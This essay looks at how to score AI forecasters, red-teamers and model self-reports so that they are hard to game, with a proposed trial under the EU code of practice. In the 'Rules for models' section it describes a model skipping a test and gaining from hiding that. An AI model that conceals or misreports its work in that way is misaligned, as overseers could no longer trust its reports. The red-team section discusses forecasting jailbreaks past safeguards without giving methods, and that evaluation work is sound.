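Many important forecasts about AI concern events years away, and betting is a poor way to test them. If a trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere, $1 in ten years is worth $0.61 to her today. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if an event happens, and she thinks the chance is 90%. The contract is worth at most 0.9 × $0.61, or about $0.55, to her. A contract that pays if the event doesn't happen is worth about $0.06, so she would bet against the event only if the price of the first contract rose above $0.94. Between $0.55 and $0.94, she won't bet at all. A price of $0.60 could therefore mean that traders think the chance is 60%, or that those who think it is 90% can earn more elsewhere.

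*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a study of 1,787 markets in which the prices of distant events were too close to 50%, by an estimated 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. To reduce the problem, Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket did so in 2025. If an exchange paid 4% interest, the most our trader would pay for the ten-year contract would rise from $0.55 to about $0.80.

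Maresca tested the idea in simulated markets with language models as traders. Moving the deadline from four days to two years distorted prices by only 0.72 points, and paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. The share of their wealth that the models invested rose from 17% to 62%. But two years is short for many questions about AI, and people may be less patient than the models. The exchanges also pay interest on a position's current value, so someone who buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50 and sees the price fall to $0.25 earns interest on $250. A forecaster who is right long before everyone else therefore earns the least interest while she waits.

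Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win, whatever interest the bet pays. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying $100 up front to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

For Yudkowsky, the bet works like a loan that he won't have to repay if he is right. If he could have borrowed elsewhere at 5% a year above inflation, the bet was worth taking if he put the chance of catastrophe above about 6%. At 2% above inflation, he would have had to put it above 35%. We can therefore infer little about his actual probability from the bet, and he may have had other reasons to accept, such as publicity. Caplan wins if the world survives, but someone who gave catastrophe a 35% chance would also have expected it to survive.

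### When the forecast is worth more than the bet

A small bet does little to deter a forecaster who gains a lot by exaggerating. Suppose the head of an AI company believes there is a 30% chance that its next model will reach some milestone by December. He announces that it certainly will, and bets $10,000 on it at even odds. His expected loss is $4,000, but if the announcement raises the value of his $100 billion company by just 0.01%, its shareholders gain $10 million.

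The bet may make the exaggeration more convincing, since $10,000 sounds like a lot to most people. For his expected loss to reach $10 million, he would have to bet $25 million, and he might struggle to find anyone to take the other side. His shares in the company are probably a much larger stake, but they can rise as soon as investors believe the forecast, long before anyone knows whether it was right.

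## How could forecasters and evaluators be scored so that gaming is harder?

A bet covers one prediction, chosen by the bettor. To judge a forecaster, people need her whole record, including the predictions she got wrong.

Suppose a forecaster makes 40 yes-or-no predictions about AI and gives each an 80% chance. Only 20 come true. Her Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 she would have received for saying 50% every time. But if she publishes only ten of the predictions that came true, readers see a score of 0.04. A better scoring system has to prevent selective publication from improving a forecaster's apparent record.

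### Registers and sealed forecasts

The basic tool is a public register, run by someone other than the forecasters. Each entry has a number, a date, an exact question and a deadline. A forecaster can revise a forecast by adding a new entry, but she can't edit or delete an old one. She therefore can't reinterpret a forecast later or present her last revision as her only forecast.

Some forecasts can't be published right away. An employee's forecast might reveal the company's plans, and a red-teamer who has found a way past a model's safeguards shouldn't describe it until the developer has fixed it. They can publish a cryptographic hash of the text instead. SHA-256, a standard method, turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string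 or to find two texts that share one. When the forecaster later publishes the text, anyone can check that it matches the string.

A reader can work out a short forecast from its hash by guessing the question's wording and hashing it with each of the 101 whole percentages, which takes a computer an instant. To prevent this, the forecaster should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and reveal both later.

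A hash proves that a text existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A forecaster could seal a forecast of 80% and another of 20% on the same question, then open only the one that turned out better. To prevent this, the registrar has to count every sealed forecast and publish a deadline for its author to open it.

### The charge for leaving a forecast sealed

The registrar also has to decide how to score forecasts that their authors never open. Treating each one as a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, might seem fair. Here is what our forecaster's score would be under different charges:

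| Charge for each unopened forecast | She opens 10 hits | She opens all 20 hits | She opens everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

With a penalty of 0.25, she still gains by hiding her misses, because each would score 0.64 if she opened it. A penalty of 0.64 would be enough to stop her, but not somebody who said 95% and was wrong, whose forecast would score 0.90. Only a penalty of 1, the worst possible Brier score, ensures that nobody gains by hiding a forecast. The logarithmic score has no worst value, so a registrar who used it would first have to restrict forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%.

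The penalty of 1 for each unopened forecast also makes it pointless to seal opposite forecasts. A forecaster who sealed both 80% and 20% would average a penalty of 0.52 if she opened only the better one and 0.34 if she opened both. A single forecast of 50% would have given her a lower penalty of 0.25.

The penalty is harsh on people who lose their files. One lost forecast out of 40 would raise our forecaster's score by about 0.017, the same margin by which superforecasters beat the market on ForecastBench. A trusted third party could keep a copy of each text to prevent this. If a red-teamer's finding is too dangerous to publish, the third party could check it privately and report only the score.

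### One person with many accounts

A forecaster can game her track record by opening several accounts and abandoning the bad ones. Suppose she opens 20, and each account answers every yes-or-no question by coin toss, giving the chosen answer a probability of 80%. After ten questions, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one account has eight or more right, for a Brier score of 0.16 or better. After 40 questions, the chance that any account has a score that good is about one in 550. Whoever keeps the scores should therefore not rank anyone on a short record.

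A minimum track record length won't stop somebody who can open thousands of accounts by computer, so the registrar has to verify identities. Forecasters could still use pseudonyms in public, as long as the registrar knows who they are and combines each person's accounts into one record. Similarly, the register should list all of a developer's AI forecasters together, and anyone judging the best one should correct for the number of tries, as with trading strategies.

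### Resolvers, crowds and stakes

An independent resolver has to rule on whether each event happened, but the ruling can still miss the point of the question. TradeSports once ran a market on whether North Korea would test a missile. North Korea launched one, but the market resolved as "no" because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. A resolver free to follow the spirit of the question could have avoided that result, but forecasters will lobby such a resolver. Sealed forecasts help a little, because if forecasters open them only after the ruling, the resolver doesn't know whose record depends on it.

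A Brier score on its own doesn't show how hard the questions were, so the register should also collect a crowd forecast at the same time as each individual one. Zhang and Stadie score AI forecasters by

(crowd forecast − outcome)² − (own forecast − outcome)²

so that a positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd. Suppose the crowd gave 60% to each of our forecaster's 40 events. Its Brier score is 0.26, and she did worse by 0.08. If she then adds 60 near-certain predictions to her record, her own Brier score improves from 0.34 to about 0.14. But the crowd gets those questions right too, so she still trails it, by 0.032 on average.

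This comparison gives forecasters a new reason to open extra accounts. If ten people say 70%, five fake accounts that say 10% will pull the average down to 50%, and anyone who says 70% will appear to beat the crowd if the event happens. The registrar should use the median instead, which would stay at 70%. The crowd's forecasts should be sealed too until everyone has answered, so nobody can copy them.

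A forecaster's stake should be proportional to what she gains by exaggerating. If raising her forecast from 0% to 100% is worth $10,000 to her, then by the formula in the first section, limiting her exaggeration to two percentage points requires a penalty of $250,000 times her Brier loss. An honest forecaster who said 50% would lose $62,500 on every question. The organisers could instead charge her only for the difference between her loss and the crowd's. This doesn't change her incentives, because she can't affect the crowd's loss, and she would pay nothing on average if she were as accurate as the crowd. But she could still lose $27,500 on one question if she said 60%, the crowd said 50% and the event didn't happen. Few individuals could accept such terms, so for most the main stake will be their reputation, and readers should remain sceptical of anyone who gains much more from being believed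 than their reputation is worth. If the organisers offer a prize instead, they can avoid rewarding gamblers by choosing the winner in a lottery weighted by score.

### Rules for people who forecast AI capabilities

Capability forecasters can inflate their track records mainly by choosing their own questions, so the registrar should publish a common list. Forecasters should be scored relative to the crowd, with a skipped question counting as zero, the same as matching the crowd's forecast. They can add their own questions, but the register should show those results separately.

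For a milestone such as an Automated Coder, a forecaster should give its probability by each of several fixed dates instead of a single median. The registrar can then start scoring her after a year. If she also has to answer the old question once more whenever she adopts a new one, her probabilities will show whether a revision changed her view of the pace of AI or only the definition. When a question can close early, the registrar should fix each day's weight in advance to avoid the fault that Sempere and Lawsen found in time-averaged scores.

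### Rules for red-teamers

A red team that reports no serious failures should register how many people searched, for how many hours, and with what access. It should also list the changes that would make its result out of date, such as substantial further training. Staufer and colleagues call these obsolescence criteria and recommend including them in audit cards. If someone later breaks the model, the team can blame a change to it only if that kind of change was on the list.

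An evaluation team should also forecast the chance that someone else will demonstrate a serious failure within, say, 90 days of release. Then even a team that reports finding nothing makes a prediction that can be tested. If someone demonstrates a failure in that time, a team that said 5% gets a Brier loss of 0.90, and one that said 40% gets 0.36.

The hours offer a rough starting point for this forecast. Suppose that failures turn up at some constant rate per hour of searching, and that before the test every rate seemed equally likely. If the team finds nothing in h hours and outsiders will search for H hours, the chance that they find something is

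H/(h + H).

If a team has searched for 200 hours without success and outsiders will search for another 1,800, the rule gives a 90% chance that the outsiders will find a way past the safeguards. After 3,000 fruitless hours, the chance falls to 38%. The rule assumes that outsiders are as skilled as the team and have similar access. It also gives too much weight to very high rates of discovery, so a team with good reason to trust the safeguards could forecast a lower chance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a check that thousands of hours of red-teaming can't find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards. Under this rule, a test of that length that finds nothing lowers the forecast far more than a fruitless afternoon would.

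Asking red-teamers to forecast failures after release creates some problems of its own. If nobody looks for failures after release, even a careless team's low forecast will appear right, so the organisers need to pay a second team for a fixed amount of searching. A red-teamer who has forecast a high chance of failure could also tip off a friend about a failure she already found. Before release, she should submit a sealed record of everything she found, and the resolver should disregard any later discovery that matches it. Reporting a failure must also always pay more than forecasting one, or she might keep it to herself and forecast a 95% chance of failure.

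The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already gives outside testers some of what they would need. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. That limit would also be a sensible default for when to open a sealed finding.

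### Rules for models

The software that runs a model can log its stated confidence on every task, so keeping a complete record takes little effort. Checking every answer would cost too much, but checking a random 5% of 10,000 tasks gives 500 scored forecasts, and the model can't predict which ones will be checked. A useful baseline is the score the model would get by always stating its average success rate. In the terminal tasks described earlier, all three models scored worse than this baseline.

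Scoring must not punish a model for admitting what it did wrong, which the Brier score can do by accident. Suppose a model says it is 90% confident, then admits that it skipped a test, and the scorer marks the task as failed because of the admission. The model's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.81, so it would have done better to stay silent. Scorers should therefore judge each task only by the random checks. The model should also give a second probability after the work, so that it can lower its confidence to 10% and earn a good score if the solution does fail. Any longer account of what it did should go in a separate report with its own reward, as in OpenAI's experiments with confessions.

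### Questions that resolve too late

Outcomes can't be used to score a forecast for 2060 in time to be useful, or to score a forecast about what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted. For such forecasts, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters into groups and rewarding each person for predicting another group's answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains that if each group expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

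Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve, so that they could check the answers. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule or a control group. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, reports that 1,284 people recruited online each answered ten forecasting tasks. The reciprocal scoring group spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the proper scoring group, and was slightly but not significantly less accurate.

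This may not have been a fair test of the method, according to the review. If participants thought the people they were predicting were more skilled than themselves, their best strategy was clearly to aim for the truth. Two groups of equal skill would have less reason to trust each other's accuracy. The experiment also can't show that the method works on questions about 2060, for which nobody has had any feedback.

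Reciprocal scoring discourages forecasters from using private information, and more data wouldn't fix this. If a forecaster's loss is the squared difference between her answer and the other group's median, her best answer is whatever she expects that median to be. Suppose the public evidence points to 30%, but she knows something that would justify 60%. She should say 30% unless she thinks the other group knows it too. For the same reason, the method rewards any bias that both groups share, which is a serious problem for questions about catastrophic risk if the people who volunteer to answer them tend to think alike.

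Forecasters can also answer intermediate questions that resolve sooner and bear on the distant one. Say that a forecaster gives a 30% chance to some event by 2045. She gives a 25% chance to a certain sign appearing by 2028, and says she would then raise her long-range forecast to 60%, or otherwise lower it to 20%. By the identity in the section on revisions, the sign removes on average

0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03

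of her uncertainty, which started at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. That is about a seventh. If a different sign had even odds and would move her only to 32% or 28%, it would remove 0.0004, and scoring her forecast of it would say almost nothing about 2045.

She should register the 60% and the 20% in advance. If the sign appears and she stays at 30%, readers can ask her why. Without those numbers, she could decide afterwards that the sign had never mattered.

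*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes combining the two methods by having forecasters predict which intermediate questions others will judge most informative. There is little evidence so far that skill on intermediate questions carries over to distant ones. Metaculus, in an analysis of its own AI forecasts, cautioned that a good record across many AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. For example, knowing how much computing hardware will be available may be necessary but not sufficient for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

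### How many questions does it take?

Suppose two forecasters answer the same independent questions. On each one, the likelier answer has probability p. One forecaster reports p, and the other's report is off by g. The average difference between their Brier losses is g², and on a single question that difference has a standard deviation of 2g√(p(1−p)). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

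N = 7.85 × 4p(1−p)/g²

questions, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the standard figure for those two percentages. If p is 80%, the results are these:

| The weaker forecaster says | Average gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 56 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 126 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 502 |
| 75% | 0.0025 | about 2,000 |

Halving the weaker forecaster's error quadruples the number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the tournament that first identified superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and those took nine months to collect. By the formula, 100 questions can separate a good forecaster from a mediocre one but not from another good one.

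Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If 100 questions about AI fall into ten groups of ten, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.3, they provide as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27, independent questions.

Metaculus's record on AI questions shows how much room for argument a small sample leaves. Critics had calculated a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of these questions and called that close to chance. Metaculus found 0.207 on all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, and said that nobody could get such a score by chance given enough questions. But 64 questions is not many, and in Metaculus's own simulation a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. If every forecast had been 29% or 71%, the gap between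 0.207 and 0.25 would be about 1.8 standard errors, which is decent but not conclusive evidence of skill.

### What the arrangement would cost

Many people would refuse to register their forecasts. A podcast guest who can now predict anything without being scored would have to write exact questions, reveal sealed forecasts on time and leave the misses on display. Those with the most to lose, such as chief executives, might just make vaguer predictions. Journalists and conference organisers could ask speakers for a link to their record, but a registrar can't force anyone to have one. Beginners may want to practise privately, but they should have to decide before their first forecast whether their record will be public. Otherwise, only people who did well would publish.

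A register also favours questions that are easy to settle. It is easier to check whether a model passes 90% on a benchmark than whether companies are losing control of their AI systems, which is hard even to define. The crowd comparison removes the reward for choosing questions that are easy to predict, but it doesn't add important ones to the register. The registrar can give an important question five times the weight, and the scoring stays proper as long as she sets the weights before the forecasts come in. But she then has to decide which questions are important, and people will lobby her about that too.

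Secrecy also has a drawback, because forecasters who seal their predictions tend to keep their reasons to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen suggest splitting the work between people who gather information and people who forecast. The forecasters would vote for the most useful information, and would have less reason to withhold those votes because they wouldn't be competing with the people who found it. The forecasters might still hide good information from one another.

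### A trial under the EU code

AI developers who sign the EU code already have to make forecasts that a registrar could score. The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it offers developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with part of the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for most major risks, such as help with cyberattacks, including at least one that their models haven't reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and give their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

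The measures that create this duty don't require anyone to compare the estimates with what happens. Developers must send the full document to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to deal with the risks. OpenAI's public summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control. It gives no dates for reaching any of them, though the version the AI Office receives may.

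METR's template has developers fill in the dates by which they think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the current tier. That is much better than a vague range, but probabilities for fixed dates are easier to compare between companies. Suppose two developers forecast when they will reach the same tier, and both reach it after nine months:

| Deadline | Developer A | Developer B | Reached by then? |
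|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 20% | No |
| 12 months | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| 24 months | 65% | 90% | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.07 | |

Metaculus scores forecasts of dates and quantities in a similar way, by averaging the Brier score over every possible cut-off.

The tiers would need tighter wording first. OpenAI's highest cyber tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and two honest resolvers could disagree about how many systems count as "many". METR's example is closer to a usable question. A model reaches the tier when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.

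A developer also shouldn't decide whether its own forecast came true. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This caution is sensible, but the date of the crossing then depends partly on the company's decision. A resolver should record both the day the developer began to treat the model as dangerous and the day an outside evaluator measured the ability, and score the forecast using the second date.

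Developers could reasonably object that these dates reveal their commercial plans. They could instead publish a hash of each estimate and reveal the estimate itself after two years, while the AI Office holds the text. The code already requires a version number, a date and an explanation for every update, so revisions would be on record. It also lets developers draw on joint forecasts made with their competitors. Each developer should publish the hash of its own estimate before seeing the joint one, or they may all submit the same number.

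It would be many years before the trial could rank developers. The code's chairs, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, expected the code to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. With four main risks, that means 20 to 60 estimates at a time, most of them correlated. But the trial could show whether the industry as a whole expects dangerous abilities too late. If models keep reaching tiers before the dates by which their developers gave them a 10% chance of doing so, regulators should plan for earlier dates than the ones they receive.

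The technical foresight unit that the chairs recommended could do the scoring. The chairs wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. Developers and the AI Office also meet in a taskforce, which discussed safety measures in July 2026, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). They could use it to agree on common tiers and deadlines before the next round of estimates.
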